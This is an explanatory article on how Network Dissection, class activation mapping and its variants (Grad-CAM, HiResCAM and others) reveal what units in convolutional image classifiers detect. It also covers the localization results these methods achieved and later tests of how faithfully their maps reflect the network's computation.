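# Network Dissection and Class Activation Mapping: finding what individual units in a neural network detect

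## Units, channels and the first attempts to label them

Network Dissection and Class Activation Mapping (CAM) are two methods for finding out what the internal parts of a convolutional neural network respond to. A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, common in image recognition, that passes its input through many layers of small filters to make a prediction, such as the name of an object or a type of scene. Training adjusts the numbers in these filters until the predictions are right often enough, but it doesn't label what each filter detects. To understand why a network classified a photograph as a bedroom, someone has to work that out afterward.

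The two methods come from overlapping groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), which traces the score for one class back to the filters and image regions that produced it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labeled filters by comparing the places where each one responds strongly with places that people had marked as, for example, "tree" or "striped". Few time series have such labels, so *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes* (Cho, Chang and colleagues, 2020) instead extracted the stretches of a signal that activate a filter most. All three methods rely on the same few concepts, but the papers use different terms for them.

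### How a filter produces an activation map

A filter (or kernel) is a small block of weights. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe how it slides across the input. At each location, the network multiplies every weight by the input value beneath it and adds the products to get the output for that location. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0, 1 fits in four places along the one-dimensional signal 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7 and gives the outputs 0, 5, 5, 0. The output is positive where the signal rises and zero where it is flat. Because the network uses the same three weights at every location, this filter would detect a rise anywhere in a longer signal.

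Images add two complications. The filter slides in two directions, and the input has several layers of its own, since a colour photograph is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The filter then has a separate set of weights for each grid and sums over all of them. For a 3×3 filter with index k, reading M input maps, the output at position (x, y) is

$$A_k(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{j=-1}^{1} w_k(i,j,m)\, X_m(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

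where X_m is the m-th input map, the w's are the filter's weights and b_k is a constant that the network learns along with them. The outer max, which engineers call a rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. The grid of values A_k on one input is the filter's activation map. A layer usually has many filters, each of which produces a map of its own, and the next layer's filters read all of those maps together.

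VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier, is an example of the sizes involved. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, gave it 13 convolutional layers, all with 3×3 filters, and an input of 224×224 pixels. They added a one-pixel border of zeros around each layer's input so that convolution keeps the grid the same size. Five pooling layers shrink the grid, each halving it in both directions by replacing every 2×2 block of values with its maximum. Four of them come before the last convolutional layer, taking the grid from 224 to 112, 56, 28 and 14, while the number of filters per layer rises from 64 to 512. The last convolutional layer, usually called conv5_3, produces 512 activation maps of 14×14 positions. Each of its filters has 3×3×512 = 4,608 weights, because its input is all 512 maps from the previous layer.

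The fifth pooling layer then reduces the maps to 7×7, leaving 25,088 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow, in which each output has a separate weight for every input. The first two have 4,096 outputs each, and the third has 1,000, one score per class. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

The first fully connected layer holds about 103 million of the network's 138 million weights, and it treats the top-left and bottom-right values of the same map as unrelated inputs. Zhou and colleagues observed that convolutional layers can localise objects, but that the network loses this ability when fully connected layers do the classifying. CAM avoids the problem by averaging each map over all its positions and feeding the averages to a single output layer.

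### Receptive fields

Each value in an activation map can be affected only by a certain part of the input, called its receptive field. In the first layer of VGG-16 this is a 3×3 patch. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two stacked 3×3 layers have a receptive field of 5×5 and three have one of 7×7. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster, because each pooling layer doubles the number of pixels covered by a step on the grid. At conv5_3 the receptive field is 196×196 pixels, in an image only 224 pixels wide. Judged by this size alone, the activation map would be a poor guide to location, since a value in the middle of the grid could depend on almost anything in the picture.

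In practice, the pixels inside a receptive field have very unequal influence. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting paths. A central pixel can reach the output by many paths through the intermediate layers, while a pixel at the edge has very few. Their simplest case is a stack of n one-dimensional layers whose filters are two values wide, with all weights equal to one. The influence of input position t on the output is then the binomial coefficient "n choose t". With four layers, the five input positions have influences of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. As n grows, this profile approaches a Gaussian (bell curve) and falls off quickly from the centre.

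Luo and colleagues call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. They derived that its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, so the effective field takes up a smaller share of the theoretical one in deeper networks. In simulations, plotted on a logarithmic scale, the effective size grew with a slope of 0.56 and the share fell with a slope of −0.43, close to the predicted 0.5 and −0.5. The derivation assumes that every layer has the same weights, or random weights of the same variance, so it describes newly initialised networks better than trained ones. Luo and colleagues also found that effective receptive fields can start small and grow during training. Subsampling widens them too, and VGG-16 subsamples five times. Even so, a strong value in an activation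 map usually reflects a region near the centre of the theoretical receptive field and considerably smaller than it.

### What counts as a unit

The layer conv5_3 has 512 activation maps of 14 × 14 values each, or 100,352 values in total. Researchers have used "unit" to mean either a whole map or a single value.

In the CAM paper, f_k(x, y) is the activation of unit k at position (x, y), so a unit is a whole map with one value at each position. Network Dissection uses the word the same way, as do Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, who analyse "all 512 units" of conv5_3 in a VGG-16 that classifies scenes. Luo and colleagues use the word for a single value, since what they call a unit depends on only one region of the input. The meaning can also shift within one paper. When Bau and colleagues enlarge a small activation map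 to the size of the photograph, they align it with "the center of each unit's receptive field". Here "unit" must mean a single value, because the receptive fields of a whole map together cover the image.

"Neuron" is ambiguous too. Feucht and Bau (2024) explain in *Neuron Interpretation*, class notes co-written by one of Network Dissection's inventors, that some researchers call the whole map a neuron, while others call the map a channel and each position in it a neuron. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) use the second definition in *Feature Visualization*. They write a neuron as layer[x, y, z] and a channel as layer[:, :, z], where the colons stand for "every position". Within a single network, the textbook chapter *Learned Features* uses "unit" most broadly, to mean a neuron, a channel, an entire layer or the probability of a class.

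Cho and colleagues needed to talk about both levels at once, and they settled the matter in a footnote. They note that Network Dissection and CAM say "unit" for what they call a channel, meaning the whole activation map, and they call one element of it a node. In these terms conv5_3 has 512 channels and 100,352 nodes. (Further on, in relating parts of the network to classes, they drift back to "unit" for a channel.)

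The more recent *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function of the network's input that yields a single number. This covers single neurons, channels, weighted combinations of neurons, and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split a layer's activity into more interpretable components. The definition is broad so that one method can test explanations for all of these. A channel in conv5_3 yields 196 numbers per image, so to fit the definition, one can either condense its map to a single number, such as the maximum, or treat each pixel as a separate input. The paper lists this choice of granularity as a component of any evaluation and classes Network Dissection as working pixel by pixel.

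The choice of word matters because some statements are true of a channel but not of a single node. A concept label belongs to the whole channel. All 196 nodes of a channel in conv5_3 apply the same 4,608 weights, each to a different part of the picture, so the filter matches the same pattern everywhere, apart from some distortion near the border caused by zero padding. When Bau and colleagues label channel 150 of their network "airplane", the label applies to every position in every image.

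A location belongs to a node rather than a channel, because only a node has a receptive field that can be drawn as a box on the photograph. Saying that the airplane is at the upper left means that particular nodes of channel 150 have high values on this image. The distinction between nodes and channels also affects how to read counts. "Fifteen units detect dogs" means fifteen out of a few hundred channels, and a reader who took it to mean nodes would think that almost none of the network detects dogs.

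### Object detectors in a network that learned scenes

CAM and Network Dissection both grew out of an earlier study of channels, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). It compared two networks with the same architecture but different training. ImageNet-CNN was trained to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 object categories, and it classified 57.4% of test images correctly. Places-CNN was trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or bookstore, and it classified 50.0% correctly. Both have 256 channels in their last convolutional layer and in the pooling layer after it, pool5, where each channel's map has 6×6 positions. The scene network was the more interesting one because its training labels named only scenes, not the objects in them, such as beds or lamps.

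A preliminary experiment suggested that Places-CNN relied on objects to recognize scenes. Zhou and colleagues took photographs that the network classified correctly and removed one segment at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the image wrong. They then repeated this with object outlines that people had drawn for the SUN database, a collection of fully annotated scenes. The segments left at the end were roughly the minimum the network needed. In bedrooms, the bed survived in 87% of cases, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. In bookstores the bookcase survived in 96%, and in art galleries the paintings in 81%. These results show which parts of a picture matter to the output, but not whether any single channel corresponds to an object such as a bed, which the rest of the study investigated.

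Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through the network, half of them centred on objects and half on scenes, and kept the images that activated each channel most strongly. To find which part of an image caused the activation, they moved an occluder of 11×11 random pixels across it in steps of 3 pixels and ran the resulting copies, about 5,000 per image, through the network. They recorded the changes in activation in a discrepancy map for each image, where a large drop meant that the occluder had covered something important. They then shifted each map to put the position of the strongest activation at the centre, and averaged the maps over the channel's top images. The average gives a typical receptive field for the whole channel, since strictly a receptive field belongs to a single node.

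The measured fields were much smaller than the theoretical ones, and the gap widened with depth. The sizes below are side lengths in pixels, assuming square fields.

| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, Places-CNN | Measured, ImageNet-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
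| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

At pool5 the measured receptive field covers about a seventh of the theoretical area. This is useful support for the later analysis by Luo and colleagues, because the 2014 measurements come from fully trained networks and a quite different technique. The two networks also have closely matching field sizes at every layer despite their different training, which suggests that field size depends more on the architecture than on the task.

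With the fields in hand, Zhou and colleagues could cut out of each top image the region that had activated the channel, and they gave these cut-outs to people to name. The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each channel a worker saw the 60 strongest images and did three things:

1. Name the theme the images had in common, in any words (for example "car", "blue" or "vertical lines").
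2. Mark the images that did not fit the theme.
3. Place the theme in one of six groups, running from simple elements and colours through textures and materials, regions and surfaces, object parts and objects up to scenes.

As a check, workers also saw three images on which the channel had strongly negative scores, and they could submit only if they marked those as not fitting. The channel's precision was the share of the 60 images that fit. Zhou and colleagues counted only channels with a precision above 75%, or more than 45 images, in their tallies of concept types. About 60% of the channels in each layer met this criterion. For the other 40% or so, workers found no theme of a word or two that fit more than 45.

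Among the channels that passed, those in the early layers mostly detected simple elements and colours, while more of those in the later layers detected objects and scenes. ImageNet-CNN had more channels for object parts, with the largest share around the fourth convolutional layer. Places-CNN had more for whole objects, although its training labels named only scenes. In pool5 of Places-CNN, 141 of the 256 channels detected objects, including 15 for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. Each lamp channel preferred a particular type of lamp, and the channels for people differed in the scale of the figures or in what the people were doing. In pool5 of ImageNet-CNN, 15 channels responded to dogs and several more to parts of dogs, which is consistent with the many animals among ImageNet's categories.

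Zhou and colleagues then asked why detectors developed for these objects and not others. A network might develop detectors for the objects that appear most often in its training images, or for those that help to tell scenes apart. Across object classes, the number of pool5 channels in Places-CNN that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in the SUN database. To test the second explanation, they measured how well each object alone would separate the scene categories and counted the categories for which it was the most informative. This count correlated with the number of channels at 0.84. The comparison favours usefulness over frequency, and the dog detectors in ImageNet-CNN also support this, though all the evidence comes from two networks of a single design.

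### How far the 2014 labels can be trusted

Bau and colleagues later checked the crowd's 2014 labels while preparing a standard of comparison for Network Dissection. They showed new raters 15 image patches for each channel of the same scene-trained architecture and asked whether the 2014 label fitted most of them. In the last convolutional layer, the raters agreed with the label for 194 of the 256 channels, and a second group of raters found 91% of those 194 labels descriptive. In the second layer, the raters agreed with the label for only 126 of 256. So the labels are reasonably reproducible for channels that respond to objects, and much less so for the textures and shapes of the lower layers, which people seem to find harder to describe.

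Oikarinen and colleagues point out a problem that more raters would not fix. Rating the images that activate a channel most strongly tests whether the concept is present when the channel fires, but not whether the channel fires when the concept is present. If a channel responds only to cats and dogs, raters would give full marks to the label "pet", but also to "animal", since every top image contains an animal. They would not see that the channel does not respond to bears and flamingos, because those images never reach the top 60. (Oikarinen and colleagues call what the raters measure "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation; Zhou and colleagues called it precision.) The 2014 criterion can therefore rule out a label that is wrong or too narrow, but not one that is too broad. It also covers only a channel's strongest activations. Sixty images are 0.03% of a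 pool of 200,000, and a channel may do something different at the moderate activations that make up most of its activity.

The 2014 study gave a partial answer, at least for objects. Zhou and colleagues ran pool5 of Places-CNN on the annotated SUN images and checked how well each object channel's active region matched the outline that people had drawn. They used the Jaccard index, which is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A channel with too broad a label would score low, because it would not respond to many of the marked objects. Many channels scored well. Network Dissection applies the same measure, under the name intersection over union, to every channel and more than a thousand concepts. It takes its labels from the annotations, so workers don't need to name each channel.

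## Class activation mapping: tracing a class score back to channels

Class activation mapping (CAM) shows which regions of an image raised or lowered a network's score for one class, such as "dog" or "living room". It requires a network that averages each of its final activation maps and feeds the averages into a single output layer, which VGG-16 does not do. Because only these two steps separate the activation maps from the class score, anyone can trace the score back to the maps exactly.

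Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, group CAM with methods that use a network's internal structure to work out what each part of an image contributed. They put occlusion, used in the 2014 study of scene networks, in a different group because it treats the network as a black box. Occlusion also runs the network thousands of times per image, while CAM runs it once.

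### From class score to map

Global average pooling (GAP) condenses the activation map f_k(x, y) of each channel k in the last convolutional layer to one number, which Zhou and colleagues write as

$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

Despite the operation's name, this is a sum. An average would divide by the number of positions, Z. The two versions differ only by a constant factor, as the end of the derivation shows, and later work such as *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) keeps the sum.

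The output layer has a weight w_k^c for each pair of channel k and class c. The score for class c is the weighted sum of the pooled values:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

Output layers usually add a constant for each class as well, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it hardly affected accuracy.

Putting the formula for F_k into the score gives a double sum, and the total is the same in whichever order one adds:

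$$S_c = \sum_k \Big( w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) \Big) = \sum_{x,y} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) \Big)$$

It may help to picture a table with a row for each channel and a column for each position, in which every cell holds w_k^c f_k(x, y). The score is the total of all the cells. Adding along the rows first gives the contribution of each channel, and adding down the columns first gives the contribution of each position. The column totals, laid out on the grid, are the class activation map:

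$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The values of M_c add up to S_c, so the map fully breaks down the score by position. Because weights can be negative, the map can be too, and its negative values mark evidence against the class. If the network computes a true average, the score is the sum of M_c divided by Z. This scales every position's contribution equally, so the map looks the same once it is rescaled for display.

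The breakdown applies to the score before the softmax. The probability of a class also depends on the scores of the other classes, so a region that adds equally to "dog" and "wolf" would appear in both maps without helping the network distinguish them. Comparing the maps of several classes on the same image gives some idea of which regions separate them. On a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

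The last step enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. A 14×14 map over a 224×224 image has one value for every 16×16 block of pixels, so the heatmap is coarse. The breakdown of the score over grid positions is exact, but its translation into pixels is approximate because it assumes that each value depends mainly on the pixels directly beneath it. In their version of VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues added a 3×3 layer before the pooling, which widens the theoretical receptive field from 196 pixels to 228, more than the width of the image. In principle, any pixel near the middle could therefore affect almost every value in the map. The heatmap is a fair guide to location only because the pixels near the centre of a receptive field have most of the influence, as Luo and colleagues showed.

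### A worked example

In a small example, the last layer has two channels on a 2×2 grid. Channel 1 is 10 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Channel 2 is 1 at the bottom left, 3 at the bottom right and 0 in the top row. For some class, the output weights are 0.5 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2. The following table shows each activation multiplied by its channel's weight.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Row total |
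|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 (weight 0.5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Channel 2 (weight 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Class activation map | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The network computes the score by pooling each channel before applying the weights. Summing over positions gives pooled values of 10 and 4, and 0.5 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 9, which matches the sum of the map. Averaging would give 2.5 and 1 and a score of 2.25, a quarter of 9, because the grid has four positions.

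Channel 2 has twice the weight of channel 1, but channel 1 contributes more to the score (5 against 4) because it fires much more strongly on this image. The map's highest value is therefore at the top left. The map doesn't show that a single channel produced this value, since fifty channels that each added 0.1 would also give 5. The rows of the table show each channel's contribution, and the map is their sum.

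### Class-specific units

In a GAP network, each channel has one output weight per class. To find the channels behind a class, Zhou and colleagues ranked them by their weight for that class and called the top ones its "class-specific units." To see what these channels respond to, they looked at cut-outs from the images that activated each one most strongly, as in the 2014 study.

They did this for a version of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, that they had adapted for CAM and trained once on ImageNet's object categories and once on the scenes of the Places dataset. For the class "Lakeland terrier", the top-ranked channels detected dog faces and body fur. For "living room" they detected sofas, tables and fireplaces, and for "classroom" blackboards, chairs and tables. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the network learns a "bag of words", in which each class-specific unit is a word and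 the class depends on which words occur in the image. That describes the last step of a GAP network quite literally. Pooling discards position, so a blackboard detector that fires at the left of the image adds as much to "classroom" as one that fires equally strongly at the right. (The earlier layers can still respond to arrangement, because their receptive fields cover large parts of the scene.)

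The ranking gives only channel numbers, though. A person gives a channel a name such as "dog face" after looking at the images that activate it most strongly, as the crowd workers did in 2014, and those images can't show that a name is too broad. The map needs no names, but it shows only where the evidence for the class lies, not which channels supplied it.

Output weights are also an imperfect measure of which channels matter. A weight is the amount that one unit of pooled activation adds to the score, so a channel that routinely has large activations can dominate the score with only a modest weight, like channel 1 in the example. The product w_k^c F_k accounts for this and is available for any image with no extra computation, but it describes only that image, while the weight is fixed for the class. And a channel with a large weight for "Lakeland terrier" may have an equally large weight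 for every other breed of terrier, in which case it separates dogs from cars but doesn't help to pick the breed.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues did take object names from annotations. They chose ten scene categories from the SUN database, with 4,675 fully annotated images, and trained a linear classifier for each category on the pooled values of a GAP network. They used the classifier's weights as w_k^c, which shows that CAM also works for categories the network wasn't trained on. For each category, they then listed the six objects that most often overlapped the strong regions of its maps, and these were often typical of the scene. The names describe regions of a class map, which combines all the channels, so they don't label any single channel.

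### Localization results in 2015

Most of the evaluation in the 2015 paper tested how well the maps could be used to find objects without training on their locations. The 2014 ImageNet challenge had a localization task in which a system had to name the object in an image and draw a box around it. A system could make five guesses, and it succeeded if one of them had the right class and a box whose IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. Zhou and colleagues trained only on class labels, whereas other entrants trained on boxes that people had drawn.

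Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, along with some late convolutional layers where necessary to keep the final feature map at 13×13 or 14×14 positions. They replaced these with a convolutional layer of 1,024 channels, a global average pooling layer and a softmax layer, then trained the networks further on 1.3 million images. To locate an object, they kept the regions of the class activation map with values above 20% of its maximum and drew the smallest box that covered the largest connected region.

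The best network, GoogLeNet-GAP, had a top-5 localization error of 43.0% on the validation images. The most quoted figure, 37.1%, comes from the test images with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, adopted because it did better in validation. The rule used a tight box and a loose box for each of the two most probable classes and one loose box for the third.

| Method, on the test images | Trained on boxes? | Top-5 localization error |
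|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet-GAP, elaborate box rule | No | 37.1% |
| GoogLeNet-GAP, simple box rule | No | 42.9% |
| Gradient with respect to pixels | No | 46.4% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| OverFeat | Yes | 29.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

Zhou and colleagues called CAM's 37.1% localization error surprisingly close to AlexNet's 34.2%, but the comparison reflects more than the difference in supervision, because CAM used GoogLeNet, a much better classifier. A GoogLeNet trained on bounding boxes reached 26.7%, about ten points better than the version trained without them, and the paper acknowledges this gap. The choice of boxes also accounted for more than five of the points that brought CAM close to AlexNet. These figures are now of historical interest as evidence that a network trained only on class labels retains a good deal of information about location.

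The change lowered classification accuracy, by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases according to Zhou and colleagues. This fits the rise in top-5 error, from 11.4% to 12.2% for VGG-16 and from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet. Top-1 error, which counts only the first guess, rose by 2.2 and 3.1 points. AlexNet lost the most accuracy, with top-1 error rising from 42.6% to 51.1%. Adding two convolutional layers before the pooling brought that error down to 44.9%.

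"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" also compared average pooling with global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each activation map and had been used for localization in earlier work. With max pooling, if a channel fires most strongly on a dog's head, also firing on the body doesn't change the pooled value, so training doesn't encourage the channel to cover the whole animal. With average pooling, every additional position that fires raises the pooled value. GoogLeNet classified about equally well with either (top-5 error was 13.2% with average pooling and 13.9% with max pooling), but its localization error was 43.0% with average pooling and 45.3% with max pooling. The difference is in the expected direction, though 2.3 points on one architecture is modest support. Max pooling also breaks the derivation above, because the score then depends on one position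 per channel and the values of M_c no longer add up to the score.

On photographs of 200 bird species, only 41.0% of the boxes met the 0.5 IoU criterion, against 5.5% by chance. Cropping the images to these boxes still raised the accuracy of species recognition from 63.0% to 67.8%, compared with 70.5% with boxes drawn by people.

### Grad-CAM: gradients in place of output weights

CAM needs one weight for each channel and class, and a network with several fully connected layers, such as the original VGG-16, doesn't have such weights. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a substitute that requires no change to the network and no retraining. They take the gradient of the class score, before the softmax, with respect to each node of a convolutional layer. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that node's value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients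 over all positions of a channel gives the channel's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here y^c is the class score and A^k_ij is the value of channel k at row i and column j. The map is then the weighted sum of the activation maps, as in CAM, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because those positions probably belong to other classes, and found that localization was worse without this step.

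In a network with global average pooling (GAP), Grad-CAM's weights are CAM's weights divided by Z, the number of nodes in a channel. The class score is the sum over channels of w_k^c times the average of A^k, so raising any one node in channel k by one unit raises the score by w_k^c/Z. All the gradients in the channel therefore equal w_k^c/Z, and so does their average, which Grad-CAM uses as the channel's weight. Grad-CAM's map is then CAM's map divided by Z, with the negative values removed, and the division has no visible effect once software scales the map for display. This holds for the last convolutional layer of many common classifiers, including ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet, because they end in global average pooling.

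Grad-CAM's advantage is that it also works on networks without the global average pooling (GAP) layer that CAM requires. On the ImageNet localization task, Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG-16 had a top-1 localization error of 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM on the GAP version, although CAM had a lower top-5 error (45.1% against 46.4%). The unmodified network also classified better, with a top-1 classification error of 30.4% against 33.4%. Because Grad-CAM needs only a differentiable output, Selvaraju and colleagues could also apply it to networks that write captions or answer questions about images.

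Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to expose a fault in a network. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on held-out images from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. The Grad-CAM maps showed it concentrating on faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the training images were men while 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images the same, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on the separate test rose to 90%. Counting the training images would also have revealed the imbalance, but the maps showed that the network was using it.

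### What the averaging loses

In a network without GAP, the gradients within a channel can differ from position to position, and Grad-CAM replaces them with their average. Suppose the 2×2 example had no pooling and the output layer had a separate weight for every position of every channel. Channel 1 has the weight 0.5 at all four positions. Channel 2 has the weight 2 at both top positions and 0 at both bottom ones. Channel 2 is active only in the bottom row, so it adds nothing to the score, which is now 5 and comes entirely from the top left. Grad-CAM averages channel 2's weights to 1 and gives the same map as before, 5, 0, 1, 3, which wrongly shows the bottom row as evidence for the class. If channel 2's weights were 2, 2, 2 and −2, the average would again be 1 and the map would still show 3 at the bottom right, although that position would lower the score by 6.

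Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed a method that omits the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then sums over the channels:

$$\tilde{A}^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \, A^k_{ij}$$

In the altered example this gives 5, 0, 0, 0, which is correct. If a network ends in a single fully connected layer, the score is a sum of weight times activation over all channels and positions, plus a constant. The gradients are the weights, so HiResCAM shows the terms the network added up. Draelos and Carin prove that the map is faithful in this case, meaning it shows the locations the network used. They also prove that HiResCAM reduces to CAM when the network has a GAP layer. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has this guarantee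 for networks with several fully connected layers, like the original VGG-16, or for earlier layers of any network.

To measure the difference between HiResCAM and Grad-CAM, Draelos and Carin built versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without GAP, since the two methods would otherwise have produced the same maps. They used PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlines of 20 kinds of object, and computed the distance between each method's map and the true contributions. HiResCAM's distance was 0, as expected from the proof. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the class and the network, though the size of these distances is hard to interpret.

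Grad-CAM's maps looked better, although they were further from the network's calculation. They overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects (a mean IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on ResNet-34, and 29.4% against 28.9% on DenseNet-121). Crowd workers also compared pairs of maps for 250 images without knowing which method had produced each map. For most classes, they judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. Draelos and Carin think the averaging spreads the highlight beyond the parts that the network used, so it happens to cover more of the object.

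Draelos and Carin conclude from this that a map's overlap with the object can't show whether the map is faithful, which also applies to the localization results of 2015. If a network recognizes trains by the tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and scores badly on overlap with the train, while a map that wrongly highlights the train scores well. A map known to be faithful can instead be used to check the network. Draelos and Carin infer from the low overlap of HiResCAM's maps that their two networks relied partly on the background.

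### Maps over parts of the image that a network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the same weakness by building a network that cannot use part of its input. They took a network like VGG-16, removed its last pooling layer, and fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of the last grid to the first fully connected layer. Tracing receptive fields back to the image, they calculated that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the output. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs, with a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for a version without the fixed weights.

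They then made two sets of 100 images with an animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. They made one set by joining pieces of two photographs and the other with an image generator. For each CAM method, they computed how much of the map's total strength (Euclidean norm) lay in the blind strip, where a faithful map should have none.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
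|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

All the methods in the table except HiResCAM highlight part of the strip that the network could not use, including Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which use no gradients. Like Grad-CAM, these two give each channel a single weight. Because the norm squares the values before adding them, a map with the same value everywhere would score 49%. Grad-CAM's 22% is well below that, so its map was still informative even though it wrongly highlighted the strip. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform map.

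HiResCAM's enlarged map was zero over the lower 61% of the image, although the network's output could depend on all but 24% of it. The five rows of nodes that the network could use are at the top of the grid, so enlarging the grid places their values at the top of the image, but their receptive fields extend much further down. CAM enlarges its grid in the same way, so a blank region in any of these maps is weak evidence that the network did not use that part of the image.

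Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a related result for a small network with random weights and one output layer. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive at any position with some activity beneath it, even if the output layer doesn't use that position. This is less striking than the experiment because Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero, so a sum that is equally likely to be positive or negative becomes positive on average. The experiment matters more because it shows the problem in a trained network with reasonable accuracy.

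A class activation map can change substantially after a tiny change to the image, even though it adds up exactly to the class score. Gu and colleagues trained a small GAP network on traffic signs and searched for tiny image changes that would move the strongest positions in its map. On one "no entry" sign, they could guarantee that the 15 strongest positions would stay the same if no pixel value changed by more than 0.0009. With changes of up to 0.07, only 3 of the 15 were still among the strongest. Since the map still adds up to the score on the altered image, the instability comes from the network's calculation, not from an error in CAM. The map for one photograph may therefore not hold for another that looks the same to a person.

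### Recent tests of faithfulness

Building a blind network is a lot of work, so most researchers test faithfulness by altering the image. Selvaraju and colleagues did this for Grad-CAM in 2016. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how the class score changed, and compared those changes with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful, but both figures are low. Part of the disagreement may come from the test itself, since covering a patch creates an image unlike those the network was trained on.

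Many more CAM methods have appeared since then, along with more tests to evaluate them. *Deletion* removes the most highlighted pixels first and records how fast the class probability falls, while *insertion* adds them back and records how fast it recovers. *Average drop* measures how much confidence the network loses when its input is only the highlighted region. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, describes evaluation as a lasting source of disagreement among researchers. *CAMBench-QR* (2025), a benchmark built on images of QR codes, reports that no method does best on every criterion.

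One comparison suggests that sharper maps can be less faithful. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 images of hand signs. Grad-CAM++ produced tighter highlights, covering the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Grad-CAM did better on deletion (0.081 against 0.110, where lower is better) and insertion (0.888 against 0.774, where higher is better). When the network saw only the highlighted region, its confidence fell by an average of 54% with Grad-CAM and 97% with Grad-CAM++. The researchers attribute Grad-CAM's better results to the network gathering evidence from the whole hand. The deletion and insertion results are better evidence than the average drop in confidence, which favours larger regions because they leave more of the image in place.

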